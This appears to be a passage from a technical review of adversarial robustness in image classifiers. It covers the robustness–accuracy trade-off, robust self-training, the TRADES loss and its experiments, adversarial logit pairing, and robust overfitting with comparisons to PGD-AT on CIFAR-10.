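Robust classifiers can need more data even when the classes are well separated. *Sample Complexity of Adversarially Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data* (2020) proves this for classes that a linear boundary separates with a margin of exactly the attack radius $r$. A robust classifier may then need a number of examples proportional to the input dimension $d$ divided by the robust error allowed, even where an accurate classifier is easier to find. With some extra margin, the number no longer depends on $d$. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) similarly attributes the difficulty to getting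 robust classifiers to generalise, and stresses the amount of training data.

This explains low robust accuracy better than it explains lost clean accuracy. In the Gaussian model, the classifier that averages many examples is more accurate on both clean and attacked inputs, so gaining robustness does not lower clean accuracy. Explaining why adversarial training would make a network less accurate on ordinary images requires another argument.

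### How correct extra data can raise clean error

*Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2020) studies linear regression without noise, in which the true function is $y = x^\top\theta^*$ and makes no errors on clean or perturbed inputs. The learner has fewer examples than features, so many weight vectors fit the data exactly, and the learner chooses the shortest one.

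Their simplest example has three features. Suppose the true weights are $\theta^* = (2, 0, 1)$ and the only training input is $(0, 0, 1)$, with target 1. The shortest weight vector that fits is $(0, 0, 1)$, which gets the first weight wrong by 2 and the other two right. If the features are uncorrelated and their mean squares in the test data are 1 for the first and 10 for the second, the expected squared error on clean inputs is $1 \times 2^2 = 4$.

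Adding the input $(1, 1, 0)$ with its correct target, 2, requires the first two weights to add up to 2. The shortest way to do this is to set both to 1. The new weights, $(1, 1, 1)$, are closer to $\theta^*$ than before. But half of the correction went to the second weight, which had been right, and errors in that weight count ten times as much. Clean error therefore rises to $1 \times 1^2 + 10 \times 1^2 = 11$.

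Raghunathan and colleagues derive a general formula for the change. Let $\Sigma = \mathbb{E}[xx^\top]$, let $v$ be the change in the weights caused by the extra data, and let $w$ be the error that remains in them. Then

$$\text{clean error before} - \text{clean error after} = v^\top \Sigma v + 2 w^\top \Sigma v.$$

The first term is never negative and measures the benefit of the new information. The second can be negative when fitting the new points creates errors in directions that matter more on test data. In the example, the terms are 11 and −18, so clean error rises by 7. Clean error can't rise if every direction matters equally ($\Sigma = I$), or if the training and extra points together determine all the weights.

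The point $(1, 1, 0)$ isn't a close copy of the original training input, but another example does use close copies. Its true function is a staircase, and the learner fits a cubic spline, which is a smooth curve. With a few training points, the curve is a straight line that follows the staircase well. Adding perturbed copies of those points makes the curve flat around each one, as the true steps are, but much less accurate further away.

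The remedy is robust self-training, which earlier researchers had introduced to improve robustness. It first trains an ordinary model on the labelled data and uses that model to label a large set of unlabelled inputs. It then trains a robust model on clean and perturbed versions of both sets. In the linear case, the method considers only weights that fit the labelled data and give the same predictions under perturbation. Among these, it chooses the weights whose predictions on the unlabelled inputs are closest to the ordinary model's, so differences between the two models count most in the directions where the inputs vary most.

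In the three-feature example, the method still requires the first two weights to add up to 2, but it now puts most of the correction where it adds little clean error. The weights are about $(1.82, 0.18, 1)$, and the clean error is 0.36. Raghunathan and colleagues prove that, in noiseless linear regression with unlimited unlabelled data, robust self-training never has a higher clean error than the ordinary model, and its robust error equals its clean error.

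They tested the method on CIFAR-10 with 500,000 unlabelled images, using a WRN-28-10 and a 20-step gradient attack at 8/255:

| Training | Unlabelled images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | No | 95.2% | 0.8% |
| PGD-AT | No | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| TRADES | No | 84.0% | 55.4% |
| Ordinary self-training | Yes | 96.4% | 0.3% |
| Robust self-training with PGD-AT | Yes | 91.8% | 58.5% |
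| Robust self-training with TRADES | Yes | 89.7% | 63.1% |

Robust self-training raised clean and robust accuracy by several points. Another method, which only penalised changes in predictions on unlabelled images without using the ordinary model's labels, had 83.2% clean accuracy, so the labels seem to matter as well as the extra images. However, the best clean accuracy of a robust self-trained network is 3.4 points below ordinary training and 4.6 below ordinary self-training with the same images. The PGD-AT figures are identical to those Mądry and colleagues published for their own network, so different training details may account for some of the improvement.

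In a separate experiment, Raghunathan and colleagues trained smaller networks on parts of CIFAR-10. The clean accuracy lost to adversarial training shrank as the number of labelled images grew, as their explanation predicts. At small radii, robust self-training gave higher clean accuracy than ordinary training at every size they tested, although ordinary training used no unlabelled images. They leave open whether enough unlabelled data could eliminate the trade-off. Their proof covers only linear regression, and training a deep network doesn't necessarily select a function by a rule like the shortest weight vector.

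### Robust classifiers may need to be more complex

In *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity*, Nakkiran (2019) argues that the trade-off may exist only within the class of models researchers are using. His first example has the same form as the ±1 model of Schmidt and colleagues. Each of $n$ features equals the label with probability 0.51 and its opposite with probability 0.49, and the attacker can change every feature by 0.5.

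A linear classifier can add up the features and take the sign of the total. With 40,000 features, the total has a mean of 800 on the correct side and a standard deviation of about 200, so the classifier is almost always right, but an attacker can move the total by 20,000. Using fewer features doesn't solve the problem. A single feature gives 51% clean and robust accuracy, while three give 51.5% clean accuracy but only 13% robust accuracy, because all three must agree with the label to withstand the attack. Nakkiran proves that every linear classifier that adds up a subset of the features has this kind of trade-off.

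A slightly more complex classifier avoids the trade-off. Rounding each feature to +1 or −1 before adding them undoes the attack, so the robust accuracy equals the clean accuracy of the original sum. The trade-off is therefore not inherent in this distribution, unlike the one Tsipras and colleagues constructed. Nakkiran concedes that the example may be unsatisfying because rounding is an easy fix.

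Nakkiran's second example has no easy fix. The input contains a random string of bits $z$ and a number $\epsilon g(z)$, where $g(z)$ is the label, either 0 or 1, and $g$ is extremely hard to compute. On clean inputs, a classifier can read the label from the number. An attacker can erase the number, and the classifier must then compute $g(z)$ from the bits, which takes time exponential in their length. Nakkiran admits that such a function is unlikely to occur in nature, but the same trade-off would arise if $g$ were merely too hard for networks of the size in use.

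*Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult* (2022) proves a related result for networks built from ReLUs, a standard kind of unit that outputs zero for negative inputs. For some distributions, even with well-separated classes that a linear boundary can divide, the robust test error stays above a positive constant unless network size grows exponentially with $d$. Robustness on the training set alone doesn't require this growth.

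Raghunathan and colleagues doubt that limited model capacity explains the loss, because deep networks are expressive enough to fit even randomly labelled images. But fitting 50,000 images is easier than representing a function that is robust on every image the network might be given. The memorised test set of Yang and colleagues also leaves open whether networks can represent such a function. The capacity results, however, show only that difficult distributions exist, and nobody has shown that photographs follow one.

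### What happens to the decision boundary

Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training*, place no limit on the classifier's capacity. They study classification with two classes, where the classifier can assign any region of the input space to class 1. They compare $A_0$, the region that the most accurate possible classifier (the Bayes classifier) assigns to class 1, with $A_\epsilon$, a region that minimises the error under attacks of radius $\epsilon$.

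By geometric accuracy they mean how closely these regions match, which they measure by the Hausdorff distance:

$$d_H(A_\epsilon, A_0) = \max\Big\{\sup_{x \in A_\epsilon} d(x, A_0),\; \sup_{x \in A_0} d(x, A_\epsilon)\Big\}.$$

The distance between two regions here is the furthest that any point of one lies from the other, within a bounded part of the space. Suppose the class probability densities vary smoothly near the boundary of $A_0$, and the difference between them grows at least in proportion to the distance from that boundary. Then $A_\epsilon$ converges to $A_0$ as $\epsilon$ shrinks. The distance between $A_\epsilon$ and $A_0$ is at most a constant times $\sqrt{\epsilon}$ if the boundary of $A_0$ may have corners, and at most a constant times $\epsilon$ if it is smooth. Quartering the radius $\epsilon$ therefore halves the first bound and quarters the second.

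In the proof, a robust region extends a distance $D$ too far into class 0's side of the true boundary. Cutting out a ball around the furthest point improves the classifier there, because class 0 is more likely by a margin of order $D$. But it also exposes nearby class 1 inputs to attack, which adds error of order $\epsilon/r$ for a ball of radius $r$. Near a corner, $r$ has to be of order $D$ to keep the ball on the correct side of the true boundary. If $D$ were much larger than $\sqrt{\epsilon}$, the improvement would exceed the added error, so the region could not have been optimal. When the boundary is smooth, $r$ doesn't have to shrink with $D$, which gives the better rate.

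An earlier bound by two of the same researchers was of order $\epsilon^{1/(d+2)}$, where $d$ is the input dimension. A CIFAR-10 image has $d = 3{,}072$, so that bound hardly shrinks as $\epsilon$ falls. The new rates don't depend on $d$, but the constants do, and in the smooth case the constant is typically proportional to $d$. The new bound may therefore be too loose to be informative at $\epsilon = 8/255$.

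Geometric accuracy also differs from clean accuracy. Shifting the boundary changes the predictions only for inputs between its old and new positions. Near the true boundary, the two classes are almost equally likely, so these changes reduce clean accuracy only slightly. In the smooth case, the strip between the two positions has a width of order $\epsilon$, and the class densities within it differ by order $\epsilon$, so the loss of clean accuracy there is of order $\epsilon^2$.

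The result doesn't contradict the theorem of Tsipras and colleagues, which concerns a fixed radius large enough to reverse the weak features. That theorem applies to every classifier, not just linear ones as Morris and colleagues describe it, so a more flexible model wouldn't avoid the limit.

They prove that the same convergence rates hold with high probability for finite training sets, but this requires on the order of $\epsilon^{-Cd}$ examples, with $C$ between 1.5 and 3. Even with ten features ($d = 10$) and a radius of $\epsilon = 0.1$, $C = 1.5$ gives $10^{15}$ examples, ignoring constants. The analysis also assumes that training finds an exact minimum, which nobody can guarantee for a deep network.

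### What more data or larger networks should change

If Raghunathan and colleagues' explanation is right, more training images, labelled or unlabelled, should reduce the loss of clean accuracy. The loss should disappear once there are enough labelled images to determine the function. Schmidt and colleagues' result implies that robust accuracy should keep rising with more data after clean accuracy has levelled off, but it doesn't predict how the loss of clean accuracy will change. If the network's capacity is the limit, more data should stop helping once the network has learned the best function it can represent.

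If the trade-off were inherent in the data, no amount of data would remove the gap, and more data could even widen it at first. In Kumano's simulations, the gap widened as the number of examples per task increased, because ordinary training became better at using fragile features. On subsets of CIFAR-10, the gap instead narrows as the amount of data increases, which favours the limited-data explanation within the range tested. But the subsets stop at 50,000 labelled images, so they can't show whether the gap would close or level off above zero.

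Larger networks should help most if Nakkiran is right, although a different architecture might help more than extra size, as rounding does in his first example. Larger networks would not overcome Schmidt and colleagues' limit, which applies to every learner. In Raghunathan and colleagues' regression model, extra parameters leave more weights that the data don't determine, so they could reduce clean accuracy unless the training method happens to select a solution that suits the test data. Morris and colleagues' analysis still allows a small loss at any fixed radius, even with unlimited capacity and data.

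The very small networks that Mądry and colleagues trained predicted the same class for every image, so capacity clearly matters when networks are this small. But Yang and colleagues' WRN-40-10 already classified about 93% of its training images correctly under attack, so any large benefit from making it bigger would have to come from better performance on new images.

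## How does TRADES balance clean and robust error?

Anyone who trains a robust network has to decide how much clean accuracy to give up for more robustness. At a given radius, PGD-AT has no setting for this balance, because its loss contains only perturbed images. TRADES controls it with a weight β on a second term of the loss. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, derived this loss by splitting robust error into two parts and looking for a function that gradient descent can use to lower both.

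### Clean error plus boundary error

Suppose there are two classes, labelled +1 and −1, and the classifier gives each input a single score $f(x)$ and predicts its sign. The decision boundary is where the score is exactly zero. An attack can succeed for either of two reasons. The classifier may already misclassify the unaltered input, or it may classify the input correctly but have a decision boundary within ε of it. No input falls into both groups, so the two shares add up:

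$$\mathcal{R}_{\text{rob}}(f) = \mathcal{R}_{\text{nat}}(f) + \mathcal{R}_{\text{bdy}}(f).$$

Here $\mathcal{R}_{\text{rob}}$ is the robust error, $\mathcal{R}_{\text{nat}}$ the clean (or "natural") error and $\mathcal{R}_{\text{bdy}}$ the boundary error. For example, the WRN-34-10 that Zhang and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 with β = 6 had 84.92% clean accuracy and 56.61% robust accuracy under PGD-20. Its clean error was therefore 15.08%, its robust error 43.39% and its boundary error 28.31%. If PGD-20 missed some adversarial examples, the true boundary error was higher.

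The equation holds for every classifier and doesn't imply that lowering one error raises the other. Zhang and colleagues construct a distribution for which it does. The inputs spread evenly over the interval from 0 to 1, which consists of stripes of width ε with alternating labels. With ε = 0.1 there are ten stripes, and three possible classifiers have these errors:

| Classifier | Clean error | Boundary error | Robust error |
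|---|---|---|---|
| Follows every stripe | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Follows the first four stripes, then always predicts +1 | 30% | 40% | 70% |
| Always predicts +1 | 50% | 0% | 50% |

The first classifier is as accurate as possible, but every input lies within 0.1 of a boundary, so an attacker can change every prediction. The last has no boundary but gets half the inputs wrong. Zhang and colleagues compare these two extremes. The classifier in between shows that, in this example, each point of clean error removed adds a point of robust error. The trade-off is this unfavourable because the stripes touch, so an attacker can move any input to a place where the other label is correct. The CIFAR-10 images that Yang and colleagues measured are much further apart.

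### An upper bound on robust error

Clean and boundary error both count inputs, so a tiny change in the weights usually changes neither, and gradient descent can't minimize them directly because their gradient is usually zero. The usual solution is to minimize a surrogate loss $\phi(\alpha)$ instead, where $\alpha = f(x)y$ is positive when the prediction is right. Common choices are the hinge loss, $\max\{1-\alpha, 0\}$, and the exponential loss, $e^{-\alpha}$.

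Zhang and colleagues require the surrogate to be classification-calibrated. This means that if one class is more likely than the other at some input, a score with the wrong sign always has a higher expected loss than the best score. Let $\mathcal{R}^*_{\text{nat}}$ be the lowest clean error any classifier can reach, $\mathcal{R}_\phi(f)$ the classifier's average surrogate loss and $\mathcal{R}^*_\phi$ the lowest possible average. An earlier theorem by Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe then gives

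$$\mathcal{R}_{\text{nat}}(f) - \mathcal{R}^*_{\text{nat}} \le \psi^{-1}\big(\mathcal{R}_\phi(f) - \mathcal{R}^*_\phi\big),$$

where the function $\psi$ depends on the surrogate. For the hinge loss, $\psi(\theta) = \theta$, so an average loss 0.02 above the minimum means at most 2 points of excess clean error. For the exponential loss, $\psi(\theta) = 1 - \sqrt{1-\theta^2}$, and the same 0.02 allows almost 20 points.

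Adding a bound on the boundary error gives the main theorem. For any $\lambda > 0$,

$$\mathcal{R}_{\text{rob}}(f) - \mathcal{R}^*_{\text{nat}} \le \psi^{-1}\big(\mathcal{R}_\phi(f) - \mathcal{R}^*_\phi\big) + \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|x'-x\|\le\epsilon} \phi\big(f(x)f(x')/\lambda\big)\Big].$$

If a boundary lies within ε of $x$, the attacker can reach an $x'$ whose score is zero or has the opposite sign. The product $f(x)f(x')$ is then zero or negative, and these surrogates are at least 1 for such values. They are never negative, so their average is at least the share of inputs within ε of the boundary. This term compares two predictions and doesn't use the label $y$, so the bound counts misclassified inputs near the boundary twice, once in each term.

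Zhang and colleagues also prove that the bound is tight in a worst-case sense. For any gap θ from 0 to 1, there is a distribution, a classifier and a value of λ for which the robust error exceeds $\mathcal{R}^*_{\text{nat}}$ by exactly θ and the bound holds with equality, up to an arbitrarily small difference. Their proof uses a classifier that always predicts −1 when the best classifier always predicts +1. The classifier that predicts −1 has no decision boundary, so its boundary error is zero, and a small enough λ brings the second term arbitrarily close to zero. The proof doesn't show that the second term is close to the boundary error of a trained network.

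They tested the bound on a small network that distinguished 1s from 3s in MNIST at ε = 0.1. Across four values of λ, the right-hand side exceeded the left by 0.006 to 0.007, which they describe as very small. But the robust error was only 0.0057 to 0.0066, so the bound was about twice as large as the error.

### The loss in practice

The theorem suggests training a network to minimise $\phi(f(x)y)$ plus the second term of the bound. Zhang and colleagues omit $\psi^{-1}$ for simplicity and rely on λ to compensate. The omission changes nothing for the hinge loss, but for other surrogates the two terms no longer have the same relative weights as in the theorem.

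The theorem also covers only two classes. For more, Zhang and colleagues replace $\phi$ with a multi-class loss such as cross-entropy and move λ outside it, so that $\beta = 1/\lambda$ becomes an ordinary weight. They describe these steps as heuristics. If $p(x)$ is the list of probabilities that the network gives to the classes, the usual form of the TRADES loss is

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\Big[-\log p_y(x) + \beta \max_{\|x'-x\|\le\epsilon} \mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(x')\big)\Big], \qquad \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_k p_k \log\frac{p_k}{q_k}.$$

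The first term is the cross-entropy on the clean image. The second is a consistency regulariser based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero if the two predictions are identical and positive otherwise. The formula in the original paper also allows cross-entropy here, which equals the KL divergence plus the entropy of $p(x)$, a measure of how uncertain the clean prediction is. An attacker can't change that entropy by altering $x'$, so the search for $x'$ is the same in both versions, but training with the cross-entropy version also encourages confident predictions on clean images.

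Papers differ on the order of the two predictions in the KL divergence, and Zhang and colleagues allow either order. Torchattacks, an open-source library of attacks, computes $\mathrm{KL}(p(x)\,\|\,p(x'))$ in its version of the TRADES search. The code passes the perturbed prediction first, but PyTorch's *KLDivLoss* takes its arguments in the opposite order from the mathematical notation. In this direction, the penalty is especially large when the perturbed prediction gives almost no probability to a class that is likely under the clean prediction.

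Suppose there are three classes, the first is correct, and the predictions are

$$p(x) = (0.7,\ 0.2,\ 0.1), \qquad p(x') = (0.4,\ 0.5,\ 0.1).$$

The network classifies the clean image correctly and the perturbed one incorrectly. The clean cross-entropy is $-\ln 0.7 = 0.357$. The penalty is

$$0.7\ln\frac{0.7}{0.4} + 0.2\ln\frac{0.2}{0.5} + 0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{0.1} = 0.208.$$

The total loss is 0.565 at β = 1 and 1.608 at β = 6, with the penalty making up 78% of the latter. The PGD-AT loss for the same perturbed image is $-\ln 0.4 = 0.916$ and doesn't depend on the clean prediction. Reversing the direction of the KL divergence would increase the penalty from 0.208 to 0.234.

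The move to several classes also weakens the theoretical case for the loss. Awasthi, Mao and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretically Grounded Loss Functions and Algorithms for Adversarial Robustness*, prove that minimising the TRADES loss over a given set of models doesn't always minimise the robust error over that set, even when the set contains a perfect robust classifier. The PGD-AT loss lacks the same guarantee, so this result is no reason to prefer it to TRADES, but the two-class theorem doesn't guarantee that TRADES will succeed on CIFAR-10.

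### One training step

On CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues use batches of 128 images and a radius of 0.031, which is slightly less than 8/255. Each training step works as follows:

1. The procedure copies every image and adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 to each pixel value of the copy.
2. It runs ten PGD updates on the copy with a step size of 0.007, following the gradient of the penalty instead of the cross-entropy.
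3. It adds the clean cross-entropy to β times the final penalty and takes one gradient step on the weights to lower the total.

The noise is necessary because the search can't start at the clean image. There the two predictions are identical, so the penalty is zero, its lowest possible value, and its gradient is also zero. Each step uses the sign of the gradient, so the copy would never move. PGD-AT doesn't have this problem because the cross-entropy with the true label normally has a nonzero gradient at the clean image.

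The noise can be very small. A standard deviation of 0.001, about a quarter of one level on the 0–255 scale, is enough. The gradient so close to the clean image is also tiny, but its size doesn't matter because PGD uses only its sign.

Unlike the search in PGD-AT, this search never uses the label, so TRADES can also apply the penalty to unlabelled images. In the third step, the penalty's gradient passes through the predictions for both the clean image and its perturbed copy, so the network can lower the penalty by moving either prediction toward the other.

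### Why a larger β costs clean accuracy

The easiest way to make the penalty zero is to predict the same probabilities for every image, since an attacker can't change such a prediction. These predictions are useless for classification, but only the clean cross-entropy term discourages them.

In the three-class example, a network that gave every class a probability of one third would have a clean cross-entropy of $\ln 3 = 1.099$ and no penalty, so its loss would be 1.099 for any β. The more informative prediction has a lower loss at β = 1 (0.565) but a higher one at β = 6 (1.608). For this image, the two losses are equal at β ≈ 3.6. A real network can instead become somewhat less confident, or rely less on weak features like those in the example of Tsipras and colleagues. Either change may reduce clean accuracy.

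The direction of the effect follows from the form of the loss. Let $A(\theta)$ be the average clean cross-entropy and $B(\theta)$ the average penalty on the training images. Suppose $\theta_1$ minimises $A + \beta_1 B$ and $\theta_2$ minimises $A + \beta_2 B$, with $\beta_2 > \beta_1$. Then

$$A(\theta_1) + \beta_1 B(\theta_1) \le A(\theta_2) + \beta_1 B(\theta_2), \qquad A(\theta_2) + \beta_2 B(\theta_2) \le A(\theta_1) + \beta_2 B(\theta_1).$$

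Adding the two inequalities gives $(\beta_2-\beta_1)\big(B(\theta_2)-B(\theta_1)\big) \le 0$, so the penalty can't rise when β does. The first inequality then implies that the clean cross-entropy can't fall. Both results hold only for exact minima and for the loss on the training images, so accuracy on new images could behave differently.

The clean cross-entropy doesn't have to rise either. Because CIFAR-10 images of different classes lie so far apart, a flexible enough network could bring both terms close to zero on the training set, and β would then hardly matter. In the striped example, by contrast, a small β leads to the classifier that follows every stripe, and a very large β leads to the one that always predicts +1. If β also strongly affects results on photographs, then either training doesn't find a network that keeps both terms small, or the network it finds doesn't generalise.

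### The original results

It does have a strong effect on CIFAR-10. Zhang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 for 100 epochs at each of ten values of β and tested it with PGD-20. The last column here is the difference between the two accuracies:

| β | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, PGD-20 | Boundary error, PGD-20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% | 64.78% |
| 0.2 | 89.56% | 37.71% | 51.85% |
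| 0.4 | 87.91% | 41.50% | 46.41% |
| 1 | 87.01% | 44.68% | 42.33% |
| 2 | 85.22% | 48.22% | 37.00% |
| 3 | 83.82% | 49.67% | 34.15% |
| 4 | 82.90% | 50.25% | 32.65% |
| 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% | 31.08% |

As β increases, each further gain in robust accuracy comes with a larger loss of clean accuracy. Between β = 0.1 and β = 1, robust accuracy rises by about 4.2 points for each point of clean accuracy lost. Between 1 and 5, it rises by only 1.1. From 4 to 5, clean accuracy falls by 1.18 points while robust accuracy rises by 0.39, which is about as large as the variation that Zhang and colleagues report for a single setting. Boundary error keeps falling, but over this last range most of the fall comes from images that the network now misclassifies even without an attack.

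On MNIST at ε = 0.1, increasing β over the same range raised robust accuracy from 91.09% to 95.65% and lowered clean accuracy only from 99.41% to 99.16%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this is because MNIST is an easier task.

They also trained the larger WRN-34-10 on CIFAR-10 in several ways:

| Training of WRN-34-10 | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, PGD-20 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.29% | not reported |
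| PGD-AT | 85.49% | 47.66% |
| Cross-entropy on both clean and PGD images | 85.25% | 45.89% |
| Consistency penalty with random noise | 94.64% | 0.15% |
| TRADES, β = 1 | 88.64% | 49.14% |
| TRADES, β = 6 | 84.92% | 56.61% |

With β = 1, TRADES had higher clean and robust accuracy than PGD-AT. With β = 6, its robust accuracy was nine points higher than PGD-AT's, and its clean accuracy was about half a point lower. Compared with ordinary training, TRADES lost 6.65 points of clean accuracy with β = 1 and 10.37 points with β = 6.

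The network in the fourth row used stability training, which Zheng and colleagues proposed in 2016. Like TRADES, it penalises differences between the predictions for an image and an altered copy, but it makes the copy with random noise instead of searching for the perturbation that changes the prediction most. The network had almost no robustness, which suggests that a consistency penalty is of little use without that search.

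Increasing the attack from 20 to 1,000 PGD steps hardly changed the robust accuracy of the β = 6 network, but better attacks have since reduced it to 52.92%, according to the list that Zhang and colleagues keep with their code. They recommend values of β from 1 to 10. TRADES also won the defence track of the NeurIPS 2018 Adversarial Vision Challenge, which used Tiny ImageNet and drew about 2,000 submissions. Attackers saw only the predicted labels, and the average ℓ2 change they needed to fool the winning entry was 11.41% larger than for the runner-up.

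### Adversarial logit pairing

TRADES wasn't the first method to compare a network's outputs for clean and attacked images. Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, proposed adding a similar penalty to adversarial training the year before. Their method, ALP, trains on a mixture of clean and perturbed images and minimises

$$\text{cross-entropy on both kinds of image} + \lambda\, L_2\big(f(x), f(x')\big),$$

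where $f(x)$ is the list of logits, the class scores before the network turns them into probabilities, and $L_2$ is a loss based on their Euclidean distance. Here λ is the weight of the penalty, not its inverse. Kannan and colleagues wanted to give the network information that class labels don't contain, namely that a perturbed image resembles its own original more than it resembles other images of the same class.

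ALP compares logits, whereas TRADES compares class probabilities using the KL divergence. If a perturbation adds 10 to all three logits in a three-class problem, the class probabilities don't change and the KL divergence is zero. The distance between the logits is 17.3, however, so ALP penalises a change that has no effect on the prediction.

The two methods also search for different perturbations. TRADES searches for one that maximises the same penalty that training then lowers. ALP searches for one that raises the cross-entropy with the true label (or, on ImageNet, lowers the cross-entropy with a chosen wrong label), then applies the logit penalty there. Another perturbation within the radius may change the logits much more, but the penalty wouldn't include it.

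Kannan and colleagues reported 27.9% robust accuracy on ImageNet at a radius of 16/255, compared with 3.9% for the same mixed training without the penalty. Their attacks took at most ten steps and were targeted, meaning that they tried to produce one particular wrong class. Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, ran up to 1,000 attack steps on a model Kannan and colleagues had released, and its accuracy fell to 0.6%. Kannan and colleagues accepted the result but replied that their published figures came from other, unreleased models.

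Engstrom and colleagues found that the loss around some images was bumpier than in an ordinary network, so PGD needed more steps but still succeeded. They also criticised training with targeted attacks, because a network that resists being pushed towards one specific wrong class may still be vulnerable to an attacker who will accept any wrong class.

The released model was a weak version of ALP because its training loss included cross-entropy on clean images but not on perturbed ones. Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018), in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, therefore tested several versions with up to 400 PGD steps and 100 random starts on CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet. On CIFAR-10 at 16/255, twice the usual radius, adding ALP to training on half clean and half perturbed images raised robust accuracy from 7.3% to 10.5% and lowered clean accuracy from 73.8% to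 70.4%. When all the training images were perturbed, ALP slightly lowered robust accuracy, from 6.7% to 6.4%. In the same setting on Tiny ImageNet, it lowered clean accuracy by 4.2 points and raised robust accuracy from 16.3% to 16.5%, a gain of two images out of the 1,000 tested. Mosbach and colleagues leave open whether even the larger gains were real or came from gradient masking.

Zhang and colleagues regard their calibrated loss as the important difference from ALP, because the squared or absolute distance between logits has no such theory behind it. Their main comparison of defences doesn't include an ALP model, though, and the methods differ in several ways, so the results don't show whether TRADES is more robust because of the KL divergence, a search that matches the penalty, or untargeted attacks during training.

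### The prediction about a stronger search

Ten PGD steps only approximate the maximum in the TRADES loss. Zhang and colleagues predict that a more exhaustive search, using a better solver or a different formulation of the inner problem, would produce a better defence. They did not test this prediction, but researchers have since done so with both hand-designed and learned attacks.

The argument for a better solver is that the bound contains the true maximum. If the search stops short of that maximum, the penalty is too small, and the network can have a low training loss even though worse perturbations exist within the radius.

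A different formulation might help because the KL divergence doesn't distinguish harmful changes from harmless ones. In the two-class theorem, a perturbation that makes the network more confident in its current prediction lowers the second term, so the search always moves towards the other class. The multi-class penalty rises whenever the prediction changes. For the earlier clean prediction of $(0.7, 0.2, 0.1)$, a perturbation that moves it to $(0.98, 0.01, 0.01)$ makes the network more confident in the correct class, yet the penalty is 0.594, almost three times the 0.208 for the perturbation that causes a mistake. If both perturbations are allowed, a perfect solver would choose the harmless one, while an attack based on the true label would choose the one that causes the mistake.

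A stronger search can also have the same effect as a larger β. Suppose it changes the perturbed prediction in the example from $(0.4, 0.5, 0.1)$ to $(0.3, 0.6, 0.1)$. The penalty rises from 0.208 to 0.373, and at β = 6 it contributes as much to the loss as the weaker perturbation would at β ≈ 10.7. The network may then become more robust and less accurate on clean images only because the penalty has more weight. To show that the search itself is better, researchers have to vary β for both attacks and find that the stronger one gives higher robust accuracy at the same clean accuracy.

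## Does TRADES beat plain adversarial training under strong evaluation?

In the original experiments on CIFAR-10, TRADES was nine points more robust than PGD-AT under PGD-20. Most of that lead disappears in later comparisons that stop training each method at its best point and use a stronger attack. In these, TRADES is about one point more robust on CIFAR-10 and about two points less accurate on clean images. On some other datasets it is less robust than PGD-AT.

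### Robust overfitting and early stopping

Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that adversarially trained networks get worse on new images when they train for longer, which ordinary networks rarely do. They trained a network on CIFAR-10 with PGD-AT and lowered the learning rate, which sets the size of the weight updates, at epochs 100 and 150. Robust accuracy on the test set under ten-step PGD (PGD-10) peaked at 56.8% shortly after the first reduction, then fell to 48.6% by the end of training, although the loss on attacked training images was still going down. They call this robust overfitting. Under PGD, robust accuracy also fell from 28.1% to 21.4% on CIFAR-100 and from 37.3% to 14.5% on ImageNet.

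The decline also appears under strong attacks. In *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training*, Dong, Xu and colleagues (2021) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with PGD-AT. Its accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 47.74% at the best checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) to 41.84% at the last, while its clean accuracy rose from 83.75% to 84.82%.

The simplest remedy is early stopping, keeping the checkpoint with the highest robust accuracy. Rice and colleagues also tried penalties on large weights and two ways of altering the training images, cutout and mixup. None of these beat early stopping alone. Larger networks also overfitted, although their best checkpoints were more robust.

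Early stopping changes the comparison between TRADES and PGD-AT. When Rice and colleagues trained TRADES to the end, its robust accuracy fell from 55.9% to 49.4%, so its published result depended on an early checkpoint. When they stopped PGD-AT early too, it had 57.7% robust accuracy under the PGD-20 attack from the TRADES experiments, compared with the 56.6% that Zhang and colleagues had reported for TRADES. The PGD-AT network was a WRN-28-10, slightly smaller than the WRN-34-10 that Zhang and colleagues describe. The stopping time could therefore account for the entire nine-point gap originally reported between TRADES and PGD-AT.

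Rice and colleagues chose these checkpoints using the test images, which can inflate results. This probably mattered little, because choosing with 1,000 held-out training images lowered a ResNet-18's robust accuracy only from 53.3% to 53.1%. The bigger weakness is that they compared the two methods using only PGD. AutoAttack later gave a robust accuracy of 53.42% for a PGD-AT network that they released and 53.08% for the TRADES network, but the PGD-AT network, a WRN-34-20, was twice as wide.

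### The two losses under the same conditions

Gowal and colleagues disputed the claim that PGD-AT matches TRADES. They trained a WRN-28-10 with each loss in the same code, with early stopping on held-out images. For the final test, they combined parts of AutoAttack with MultiTargeted, an attack that tries each wrong class in turn. They repeated the experiment with 500,000 extra images labelled by an ordinary classifier. They also trained PGD-AT at larger radii, but the test radius was always 8/255.

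| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Clean, with extra images | Robust, with extra images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT, radius 8/255 | 84.85% | 50.80% | 90.93% | 58.41% |
| PGD-AT, radius 8.8/255 | 82.13% | 51.65% | 90.16% | 58.72% |
| PGD-AT, radius 9.6/255 | 83.60% | 51.81% | 89.39% | 58.77% |
| TRADES, radius 8/255 | 82.74% | 51.91% | 88.36% | 59.45% |

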